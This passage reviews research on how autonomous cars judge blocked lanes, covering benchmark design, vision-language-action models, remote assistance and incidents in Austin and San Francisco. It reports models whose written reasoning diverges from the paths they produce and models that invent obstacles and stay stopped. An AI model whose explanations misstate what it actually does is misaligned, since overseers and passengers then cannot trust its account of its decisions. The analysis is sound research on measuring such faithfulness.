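where N measures the avoidance of collisions that would be the car's fault, D staying on the drivable road, P progress, C comfort and H similarity to the recorded driver. All five run from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiply the result by 100. A plan that is perfectly safe, smooth and quick but completely unlike the recording gets 50, which is lower than any system they tested. They reason that good driving in unusual scenes depends heavily on context, and that the recorded driver's choice is the most informative reference available. That is a fair argument if the driver chose well, but it penalises a car that waits safely where the driver squeezed past.

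Their own system, nuVLA, has the highest score, 73.09. A version trained only on recorded paths scored 64.98. The difference came from also training the network on written annotations about where objects were, why the driver acted and how risky the alternatives would have been. An otherwise identical network trained on a benchmark of mostly ordinary driving scored 52.63, although differences in the sensors may explain part of that gap.

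The best version of nuVLA scored 96 out of 100 on avoiding collisions and 62 on similarity to the recorded driver. Roughly two-thirds of the points it lost were for differing from that driver. The score doesn't show how many of those differences were mistakes.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tried to measure mistakes directly. They asked annotators whether each planned path in 151 WOD-E2E scenes created a danger that the recorded driver's path did not. Their reconstruction of Poutine, the system that led Waymo's original comparison, added a danger in 65% of scenes. Another leading planner, RAP, did so in 51%, and their own planner, which holds the 8.06 record, did so in 53%. Even among plans in the highest band of Waymo's rating score, 40% added a danger.

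The annotators flagged any plausible future risk, and their categories include poor-quality driving as well as hazards, so these figures are not collision rates. The annotators flagged a collision risk in 17% of the reconstructed Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's. Those rates would still be alarming in a taxi, even allowing for the difficulty of the scenes.

Sun and colleagues also argue that their measure is more reliable because different planners fail on the same scenes. The failures of Poutine and RAP overlapped by 73%, while the tenths of scenes where each had its worst Waymo ratings overlapped by 25%. This comparison overstates the new measure's advantage because both planners failed more than half the scenes under it. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 40% for failures that frequent, compared with about 5% for two random tenths.

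A more serious limitation for the bus and tree cases is that the 151 scenes exclude any with obvious uncertainty about what would happen next. The researchers removed these to reduce noise in the labels, and a bus paused in mid-turn would probably have been among them.

### Five seconds is too short

A car that stops behind the bus and one that stops behind the tree produce the same 5-second plan. With the invented numbers from the waiting calculation, only 39% of blockages that clear by themselves would do so within 5 seconds. In the other 61% of recordings, the bus would still be there when scoring stopped. Clips in nuReasoning continue for 10 seconds after the moment of decision, but 37% of these blockages would last longer than that. A rater who sees only a clip that ends before the blockage clears can't know whether waiting was right.

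The short horizon also means that a system that would wait 29 seconds and then pass gets the same score as one that would wait indefinitely.

Because the scoring is open-loop, it also does not measure a plan's consequences, such as a near miss with an oncoming car or a queue building up behind. Waymo's researchers acknowledge this limitation, but they chose open-loop scoring because simulating realistic camera images would have needed too much computing.

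### When the wrong choice plays out

In interPlan, a car scores 0 for a scene if it causes a collision or gets stuck in front of an obstacle. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 42 on interPlan, compared with 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes. It still scores 75.2 on a harder selection of nuPlan scenes, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026).

The crash sites were the hardest scenes, and seven of the eight existing planners scored 0 on them. The designers had made the outlines of the damaged cars overlap, from which a planner could infer that the cars had collided and "cannot be expected to start moving". Hallgarten and colleagues then had a language model choose once a second between manoeuvres such as overtaking and waiting, and had PDM-Closed carry out the choice. This raised the overall score to 53, but the language model often switched between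 overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that replaying the human driver's recorded path scores 14.76 on interPlan, while the same kind of replay scores 93.53 on ordinary scenes with recorded traffic. The original drivers never met the obstacles that interPlan adds, so copying their paths exactly does not help a car get past one.

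Scores on interPlan have risen unevenly since 2024. Mosaic, which chooses at each step between a rule-based planner and a learned one, scores 54.10, compared with about 95 on ordinary scenes. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) combine rules with a language model and reach 74. They trace many of PDM-Closed's failures to its inability to change lanes or update its set of possible routes. Their own rule-based planner recalculates the routes at every step, includes the oncoming lane, and relaxes the penalty for using that lane when it detects a blockage. They conclude that much of the benchmark's difficulty is geometric rather than a matter of understanding the scene.

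If so, the rise from 42 to 74 is better evidence that planners can now drive around an obstacle than that they choose correctly when to do so. The parked cars, roadworks and crashes in interPlan never clear, so a planner that treated every stationary vehicle as permanent would lose no points on those scenes. A later set of 80 scenes, described in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), has the opposite bias, because it consists of jaywalkers and traffic to which the car must yield and leaves out stopped vehicles and buses.

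A benchmark's designers also decide how much it rewards waiting. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a simple planner with advice from a language model, then a version that prioritized stopping. In scenes that required understanding the situation, the second version cut the average penalty from 0.56 to 0.15. It also made a third less progress, and its overall score fell from 0.389 to 0.309, though it would have scored higher than the first version if penalties had carried more weight.

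Scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simple drivers with ones that react more realistically, and the rule-based planners' scores fell. A planner that pulls out beside a simulated bus may succeed only because the bus always brakes for it.

### Changing one thing at a time

An overall score doesn't show which features of a scene a system relies on, so Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes to test this. The routes in each pair have the same road layout, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA scene, or sometimes an empty road, and the other adds a single change. Across the seven trained systems they tested, the change lowered the success rate by an average of 22.8% relative to its original value.

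The roadworks scenes gave the clearest results. A planner called PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard version and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. It received the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain its failure. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell from 33 to 0 when they removed only the sign. Both systems had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a familiar cue, the kind of shortcut that de Haan and colleagues described.

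The systems did nearly as badly with large unfamiliar objects in the lane. The four strongest scored between 11 and 23, even though the objects were plainly visible. In one image, the obstacle shows up clearly in the lidar data, but TransFuser++ draws no box around it. A fallen tree would probably have caused the same problem.

The scenes were possible to handle, since a rule-based planner with exact information scored 94.6 after the researchers extended it to cover them. But the trained systems had learned almost entirely from CARLA, which has a limited set of objects and situations. Commercial systems train on far more varied data, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads.

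### Does any test pair the bus with the tree?

None of these benchmarks presents the same blocked lane twice, once with an obstacle that will soon clear and once with one that won't. No other published test appears to either.

The closest test is Fail2Drive's "FullyBlocked" scene, in which trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road. The car must stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. Most systems did badly. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%, and TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

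However, the matching route in each of these pairs is an empty road, so the comparison shows whether a car stops for a blockage, not whether it can judge how long the blockage will last. The hay bales disappear after a minute, just as the trucks do. In the benchmark's other scenes, obstacles that leave room to pass stay where they are. A system could therefore get everything right by waiting when the road is fully blocked and passing when there is a gap, without identifying the obstacle.

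A proper test would keep the gap, the oncoming traffic and the obstacle's position the same, and change only the evidence about how long it will stay. Comparing one bus with one tree wouldn't be enough, because a system could learn that buses move and trees don't. Each object needs both versions:

| | Will soon clear | Will stay |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | Paused in mid-turn, indicator on, a pedestrian crossing in front | Stopped at the same angle, hazard lights on, passengers waiting on the pavement |
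| Tree | A crew with a crane is lifting the trunk away | Nobody is there |

A system that judged only by the label "bus" or "tree" would get half of these scenes right and fail one scene in every row.

The test would have to run in closed loop for several minutes. If a scene counted as a success whenever the car eventually did the right thing, a car that always waited 29 seconds before going round would score very well, because about 95% of the temporary blockages in the waiting example would clear in that time. The designers could ensure that no fixed waiting time works in both kinds of scene by having temporary obstacles clear at random times between 20 and 60 seconds, and by requiring the car to start a response other than waiting within 10 seconds at lasting ones.

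When nobody is at the tree, the test should accept any sensible response, whether the car passes, takes another route or asks for help. It should award a point only when the car handles both versions of an object correctly. A car that always waits or always passes would then score 0, and one that chooses at random would score about 25%. With 100 pairs, a score of 90% would be accurate to within about 6 or 7 percentage points.

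Some pairs should also withhold the evidence at first, for example by having the bus's hazard lights come on after 15 seconds. These pairs would show whether a car revises its judgment when new evidence appears, which no test based on a single 5-second plan can show.

Much of this is possible with existing tools. Gerstenecker and colleagues have released software for placing objects in CARLA and changing one factor at a time, and their blocked-road scene removes an obstacle on a schedule. Real recordings would be more convincing, but harder to match on all but one factor. A taxi company could collect them by saving each blockage from the moment a car first sees it until the road clears. If the first car leaves, other passing cars could record the end.

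## Can models that reason in words supply the missing context?

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few fallen trees, but the internet has plenty of pictures and descriptions of them. A vision-language model trained on that material has probably learned that a fallen trunk stays put until someone removes it, and that a bus standing across a junction will usually move. Engineers hope that this general knowledge can help a car in situations its driving data barely covers.

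In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that weak reasoning now limits self-driving cars more than weak perception does. They give the example of a ball rolling into the street, where a car should infer that a child may follow. Gao and colleagues, who built SteerVLA, also hope that models that reason in words can help, but they point out that vision-language models lack the experience needed to control a vehicle safely. Engineers therefore need a way to turn the model's knowledge into steering and braking.

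### Adviser, teacher or driver

A language model can supply context to a faster planner. The planner updates the car's path many times a second to keep it clear of the bus, while the language model takes longer to interpret the scene. Waymo's taxis fit this pattern, combining a fast object-tracking component with a vision-language model.

The car could use an adviser's answer to adjust p, the probability that a blockage will soon clear. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time. With the invented numbers from the waiting calculation, a car that starts with p at 0.9 should wait 29 seconds. If the adviser immediately reports that the bus has broken down, p falls to 0.69 and the wait to 15 seconds. If it reports that the bus will move, the wait rises to 43 seconds. A wrong answer changes how long the car waits, but doesn't send it straight round a bus that is about to move.

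A language model can also help train a smaller network, either by labelling recordings or by guiding the training. The car then runs only the smaller network, which is faster but may judge scenes less well than the language model, as happened when Adkins and colleagues trained a fast network to imitate theirs. NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists several systems trained with language models in this way in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

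In the most ambitious design, called a vision-language-action model, the language model drives the car. It takes in images and text and produces both words and driving actions. Waymo has explored this design in a research model called EMMA, which generates a four-part rationale before it generates a path, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

### How Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason and then a path

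Alpamayo-R1 is NVIDIA's vision-language-action model. It takes in the last two seconds of images from two front-facing cameras and of the car's own motion. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason uses these to write a short explanation, or reasoning trace, of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A smaller network then produces the path for the next six seconds. It starts with random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in a few steps into a smooth path. This network has access to the images as well as the trace, so the path doesn't have to follow the trace.

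NVIDIA found that explanations in earlier datasets were often vague, such as advice to be cautious, or cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some explained a driver's action by something that happened afterwards. For NVIDIA's own "Chain of Causation" dataset, which has 700,000 video segments, labellers first identify the relevant evidence in the two seconds before a decision. They then choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write a reason that uses only that evidence. Language models such as GPT-5 label most of the data, and roughly 10% has human-verified labels.

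The fixed list has 15 decisions. Waiting for a bus to finish its turn fits "yield", and driving round a tree fits "out-of-lane nudge". But no entry clearly fits stopping at a tree that blocks the whole street, because the "stop" entry covers things like red lights and school buses. None covers asking for help either. The suggested notes on each object include its type, position and motion, but not how long it will stay.

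Training has three stages. The model first learns to produce paths, then to imitate the labelled reasons along with the paths. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts each scene several times, and training favours the attempts that score well. Another language model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5, rules check whether the reasoning matches the path, and a third score penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the recorded driver's path.

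When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its reasoning, the average grade for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the share of paths that matched them fell from 62% to 53%. Adding the reward for consistency raised that share to 85% and cut the path error from 2.12 to 1.92 metres. Before this training, the model sometimes wrote that the car should accelerate after a stop sign, while its path stopped halfway and never resumed. Codevilla and colleagues found a similar problem in cars that could stop but not restart.

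The paper mainly compares its model with the same model trained to produce paths without reasons. Reasoning cut the average path error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 12%, on difficult recordings, and by 4.8% on more ordinary ones. These errors count only the best of six proposed paths, and there is no way to identify that path in advance.

NVIDIA also ran 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in closed-loop simulation. The car left the road in 17% of them without reasoning and 11% with it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scenario and well within the margin of error. Other traffic replayed its recorded movements, and NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded path. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a car would perform if it went round a blockage where the recorded driver waited.

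### How SteerVLA turns reasons into instructions

SteerVLA uses two models, each built on a vision-language model with about a billion parameters. The high-level model receives a front camera image, a route instruction and the car's speed and heading over the last six seconds. It describes nearby road users, then writes a detailed driving instruction, such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction". The low-level model receives the image and the driving instruction, but not the description, and produces the car's path.

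Gao and colleagues needed training examples that linked such instructions to actual driving. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model an image with the car's future path drawn on it and prompted it to describe what the car was doing. The model then added detail from the car's speed and direction. "Continuing straight" might become "accelerates normally, then holds its speed while drifting slightly right". The researchers based the descriptions of other road users on those users' exact positions from the simulator.

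Most of SteerVLA's lead over SimLingo on Bench2Drive came from dividing the work between two models. SimLingo, a single model, scored 85.94. The two-model design scored 88.81 with the same instruction labels and 90.71 with more detailed labels and descriptions. In one scene, both systems produced the instruction to slow down behind a vehicle blocking the lane. SteerVLA slowed immediately, but SimLingo slowed too late and hit the vehicle.

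These gains come from simulation. On recordings from real streets, a version of SteerVLA with larger models performed about as well as existing methods. The instructions describe only the car's next movements, so it isn't obvious how they could include a judgement that a bus will stay for an hour.

### The bus and the tree in a reasoning trace

Suppose a car has stopped behind a bus that stands across its lane, and the model writes that the bus has its hazard lights on, that passengers are waiting on the pavement, that it has therefore broken down, and that the car should go round when the oncoming lane is clear. This invented trace can fail at three points:

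| Step | Broken-down bus | Tree that a crew is lifting away | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Hazard lights, waiting passengers | Trunk, crane, workers | The model misses the lights or the crane |
| Inferring | The bus will stay until a tow truck comes | The road will soon be clear | The model assumes that buses always move and trees never do |
| Turning the inference into a path | Go round when it is safe | Stay back and wait | The path does something else |

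If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

### Seeing: what happens when the picture is missing?

A model can describe a street convincingly without using the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models with normal images, damaged images and completely black ones. GPT-4o correctly answered 59.0% of multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving when given normal images, and 59.5% when given black ones. People given normal images scored 93.3%.

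The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which often made the answer easy to guess. An object straight ahead in the front camera, for example, is probably going ahead. Other models depended on the image much more. The largest Qwen2-VL model's score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without it.

These models are old, and current ones are much better at interpreting images. But the test is still useful, because an explanation that stays the same when the picture is removed can't be based on the picture. Xie and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o answered "going ahead" for a car whose lights showed it was turning. They left out questions that depended on such subtle cues or on several moments, so the benchmark lacks much of the evidence a driver would use to judge a bus.

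Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, try to tie a model's reasons to the image. They labelled 416,119 frames from Waymo's WOD-E2E recordings. In each frame, annotators marked up to five things that should influence the driver and ranked them by importance. The labels give each object's type, current state, likely intention and effect on the car. A model trained on them has to point to the object in the image before reasoning about it.

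Bao and colleagues trained eight models this way. The models identified the type of 90% to 98% of the objects they located correctly. Seven of the eight scored only 45% to 48% on the objects' state and 42% to 48% on their intention. The best, Alpamayo 1.5, reached 71% and 58%. Although the measures for type and state may not be strictly comparable, the large gap suggests that these models can usually recognise a bus but often can't tell what it is doing. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because the models work from a single image, which can't show whether a bus is moving or its indicator is flashing.

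Pointing to objects did improve the paths. On Waymo's rating scale, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 7.81 when it learned from reasoning that included object locations and 7.10 when it learned from the same kind of reasoning without them. Two other models gained only 0.10 and 0.21.

Models also describe things that aren't there. In simulated scenes with a pedestrian, Nguyen and colleagues found invented objects in 60% to 72% of the descriptions by ORION, another vision-language-action model, and in 3% to 21% of those by two Alpamayo models. Text in the scene, such as on a sign or a van, can also mislead these models.

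### Inferring: does the model judge how long the blockage will last?

There is much less evidence on this step, although general knowledge should help most here. The closest test is of Adkins and colleagues' PreSIST, which was least accurate on hour-long recordings, the timescale that matters most at a blocked road.

AnchorReasoning tests whether a model can explain what an object means for the driver. After training, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.84 out of 1 for explaining the effect of individual objects and 0.80 for combining them into a decision. All eight models scored lower on the combined decision. But GPT-5.2 and another language model wrote the reference explanations, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers, so a high score partly measures agreement with other language models.

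Neither AnchorReasoning nor Chain of Causation directly addresses how long an obstacle will stay. AnchorReasoning's "intention" label covers only short-term behaviour, such as turning or crossing. A model trained on these labels may still contain the information that a broken-down bus needs a tow truck, but the labels give it no reward for using that information.

Alpamayo-R1's two-second history is also too short to show how long a bus has been standing there, as are the five seconds that Waymo's forecasting network receives. Engineers could partly fix this by adding the waiting time to the text input, since a language model can process "stopped for 40 seconds" as easily as a route instruction.

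### Acting: does the path follow the words?

The most detailed test of this step uses KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 real scenes that includes road closures, accidents and construction zones. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) compared what ten models wrote with the paths they produced. A small language model identified four steering and acceleration actions in each explanation, and fixed rules did the same for each path. At least one action differed in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model.

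This measure is strict, since a model with an independent 77% chance of matching each action would match all four in only 35% of scenes. Many of the disagreements may therefore concern just one of the four actions.

The researchers also tested whether the written actions or the path gave the better plan. They used a simple program to turn the written actions into a new path, then scored both paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert. For four driving models, they removed the reasoning altogether.

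| Model | Scenes where all four actions matched | Score of the model's own path | Score when the program followed the words | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | Not tested |
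| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | Not tested |

Eight of the ten models would have driven better if they had followed their written plans instead of the paths they produced. This is less surprising for general-purpose models, which presumably have had little practice at expressing a path as coordinates. The result also supports designs in which the language model chooses an action and conventional software carries it out.

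The Alpamayo models were the exception, with the best paths but worse plans when those plans followed the models' words. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models do better when their paths don't follow their written reasoning. But even the expert driver's actions scored only 5.93 when the same program carried them out, so part of the loss probably comes from reducing a path to a few words.

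Removing the reasoning made little difference to any of the four driving models. Three of them still outscored the conventional end-to-end networks in the test, the best of which scored 3.52. Written reasoning can't explain the Alpamayo models' lead, because they planned at least as well without it. The lead could instead come from more driving data, a stronger vision-language model, or practice during training at explaining decisions.

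A model's explanation can match the path it plans without affecting that path. OneVL had the highest agreement between the two of the four driving models, yet it generates its explanation in a side branch that doesn't feed into the path. To find out whether the words affect the driving, researchers have to change them and see what the car does.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION in the CARLA simulator, where its words matched its movements in 74% to 100% of cases. They then inserted an explanation that ORION had written while braking, which shortened its planned movement over the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by about as much, and the single word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres, so ORION was responding to the text but not to its meaning.

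Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning text. On an empty road, a false statement about a car ahead shortened the model's planned movement over two seconds by about 0.39 metres. When the researchers inserted the statement at every step, the car had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds. On another empty road, the model described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. It completed the route every time once the researchers replaced the model's text with an instruction to accelerate. A car could therefore stay stopped indefinitely because its model described an obstacle that wasn't there.

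Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording by comparing text whose meaning they had changed with a paraphrase that kept it. In all four models they tested, including Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning had only a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. They also erased from the images the objects that the models had named as important. Overall, they found only a weak link between reasoning and driving.

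These results conflict less than they seem to. Manalu and colleagues measured single plans, where a change of 0.39 metres looks small, but the same change repeated at every step can stop a car. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Alpamayo on simulated images unlike its training data, which probably made it rely more on text, and they treat their figures as upper limits. Images of fallen trees may be unfamiliar to it too. If so, the text could influence the model most in the rare situations where engineers want it to help, and a wrong explanation would do the most harm there.

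Further training may strengthen the link between a model's words and its actions. The false statements affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning aimed at matching words to actions, although Alpamayo 1.5 also has more training data and a stronger vision-language model.

### Delay and computing power

Every word a model writes before it produces a path takes time. The table shows how far a car would travel at 25 mph during one decision. The figures come from different processors, so they allow only a rough comparison.

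| System | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1's design without reasoning | 0.029 seconds | 0.3 metres |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.099 seconds | 1.1 metres |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 seconds | 28 metres |
| Models trained on AnchorReasoning | 4.5 to 7 seconds | 50 to 78 metres |

Writing the reasoning trace takes 70 of Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds. At the same rate, the roughly 400 tokens that AnchorReasoning's models write would take 0.7 seconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies reasoning as the main source of delay in a related model, followed by generating the path. Delay did not affect SteerVLA's tests because the simulator waited for each answer, and Gao and colleagues had not yet tried to make the model faster.

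Processing images also takes a lot of computing power. Alpamayo-R1 turns each image into 160 tokens, so a car with 6 to 10 cameras would produce thousands of tokens for every few moments of past video. NVIDIA's main tests used only two front cameras, but a car that has to turn back at a fallen tree also needs to see what is behind the car. In a test with four cameras, a compression method reduced the number of tokens by a factor of up to 20 without making the planned paths worse.

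Delay matters less if the language model only supplies advice to a faster planner, which can stop the car behind the bus while the model assesses whether the bus has broken down. In the waiting example, a perfect answer from the model after 7 seconds would be worth about 3.1 units, compared with 1.9 for a perfect answer from a remote assistant after 20 seconds. Even a slow model could therefore be more useful than a remote assistant at a blocked road, if it were as accurate.

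NVIDIA also suggests using reasoning only in dangerous or ambiguous scenes. That would save computing power, but the car would first need to recognise such a scene. For example, a taxi that drove between cones without recognising a construction zone would not use its language model to interpret the cones.

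## What happens when the vehicle cannot decide?

However good its software is, a car will sometimes be unable to decide what to do about a bus or a strip of tape, so its designers give it a series of fallbacks. The car first slows down to give its sensors more time to collect evidence. If it still can't decide, it stops and can request advice from remote assistance. If the advice doesn't get it moving, the company sends someone to the scene. The company can also keep its cars away from places or times where it expects the problem to recur.

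Slowing down causes little disruption and is often sufficient. A car that drops from 25 mph to 10 has two and a half times as long to examine the same stretch of road, and it needs about a sixth of the braking distance. Stopping is harder to do well. A car that can't continue should reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Ideally it pulls over, but if there is no room it may stop in the traffic lane.

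### What remote staff see and may do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote assistance works. Their replies, published together beginning with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), describe similar arrangements. Remote staff see the street through the car's cameras and other sensors. Zoox's staff also see the car's planned actions, while Motional's cannot see inside the cabin. The companies differ more in what they allow these staff to do.

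| Company | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths. Specially trained staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February they had done so only in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it directly at up to 10 mph |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
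| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice, for example at an unusual road closure |

In February, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. If the same number of assistants had served the 4,488 vehicles covered by the November recall, each would have had about 64. Assistants take the next request from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

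Waymo adds in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. If so, the number of requests overstates how much the cars depend on people. A better measure would be how often an answer changes what the car does. Senator Edward J. Markey asked for both figures, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the data a trade secret.

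Motional reported that unusual static obstacles, such as fallen trees, accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026, after it had improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. The total number of interactions is unknown, but if the number of other requests had stayed constant, requests about static obstacles would have fallen by more than 99%. The cars now seem to deal with most such obstacles themselves, although these figures don't show how often they choose correctly.

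### The question about the Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop-arms were out. The street has no divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo taxi, approaching a school bus from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time in the lane to the taxi's right, before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while its stop-arms were still out, and the car behind the taxi did the same. In all, six vehicles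 passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators did. The article also reports that Waymo has been working with the school district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, so the signals may have been hard to make out on a screen. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have given the assistant an outdated picture, but this seems unlikely because a picture from a second earlier should have shown the same lights and stop-arms.

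The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals weren't active, or that the assistant couldn't see any lights, and the taxi couldn't tell which from the answer.

A person could also have noticed that it was a school morning and that children were boarding. Either would have been a reason to stay put even if the lights were unclear. Engineers provide remote assistance because people notice such context, but a yes-or-no question doesn't let them report it. If the question had been whether there was any reason to remain stopped, an unsure assistant could have said yes. The NTSB hasn't described what the assistant saw or which replies were available, so a better question might not have helped.

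Narrow questions are quicker to answer than open ones, and a company can easily check whether the answers were right. Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time. But a stopped school bus usually leaves within a minute or two, so there was little need to hurry.

Eleven days later, a Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the taxi to the kerb. In this case, the assistant could choose how to handle the situation.

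### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their cars ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The claim is more plausible when the car's own sensors can check the advice. If an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But a car asks whether a bus's signals are on because its software can't tell reliably, so it has less evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

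The vehicle can still weigh an assistant's reply against its own estimate. As an invented example, suppose the taxi's software put the probability that the signals were active at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", that probability should fall to 32%, which is far too high to drive past children. If assistants were right 99% of the time, it would still be 8%. The taxi should have kept waiting or asked a second person. Waymo hasn't said how its software combines an assistant's answer with its own estimate.

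Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) that the taxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. In Austin, the taxi stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer from the remote assistant, so a test of the driving software alone could have missed the failure.

### When every car asks at once

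On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the taxis may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some taxis waited on already congested streets.

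The taxis coped at first. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the trouble came as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve taxis by hand at least 63 times.

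A service with plenty of spare staff can still be overwhelmed. Suppose a company has 70 assistants and 3,000 taxis, each taxi asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. On average, 25 assistants are busy. If the taxis ask independently of one another, that number will nearly always stay between 15 and 35, so the company seems to have far more staff than it needs.

Suppose a power cut affects 1,000 taxis, and each asks for help once every 4 minutes of driving. They would send 250 requests a minute, but 70 assistants can answer only 140, even if they ignore every other city. The backlog grows until so many taxis are stopped that the rest send only 140 requests a minute. At that point, about 440 taxis are stopped at any moment, each for around 3 minutes.

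| Time per answer | Driving time between requests | Taxis stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 minutes | 440 | 3 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 4 minutes | 720 | 10 minutes |

If gridlock makes each scene harder to interpret and doubles the time each answer takes, the average stop becomes more than three times as long. Gridlock can also make the answer useless, because a taxi with permission to go may be blocked by another taxi. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and suggested that staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

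Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. In the example, halving the taxis' requests would bring them to at most 125 a minute and clear most of the backlog. However, it would also remove some of the human checks on the software's decisions. That is reasonable if the software already handles dark signals well, as the 7,000 crossings suggest, but it would be a bad idea around school buses.

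Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled taxis reflected an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A company can monitor how many cars are waiting for help and take cars off the road before the queue grows too long. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Waymo paused its service only after the streets had filled. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie saying he had called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars' removal.

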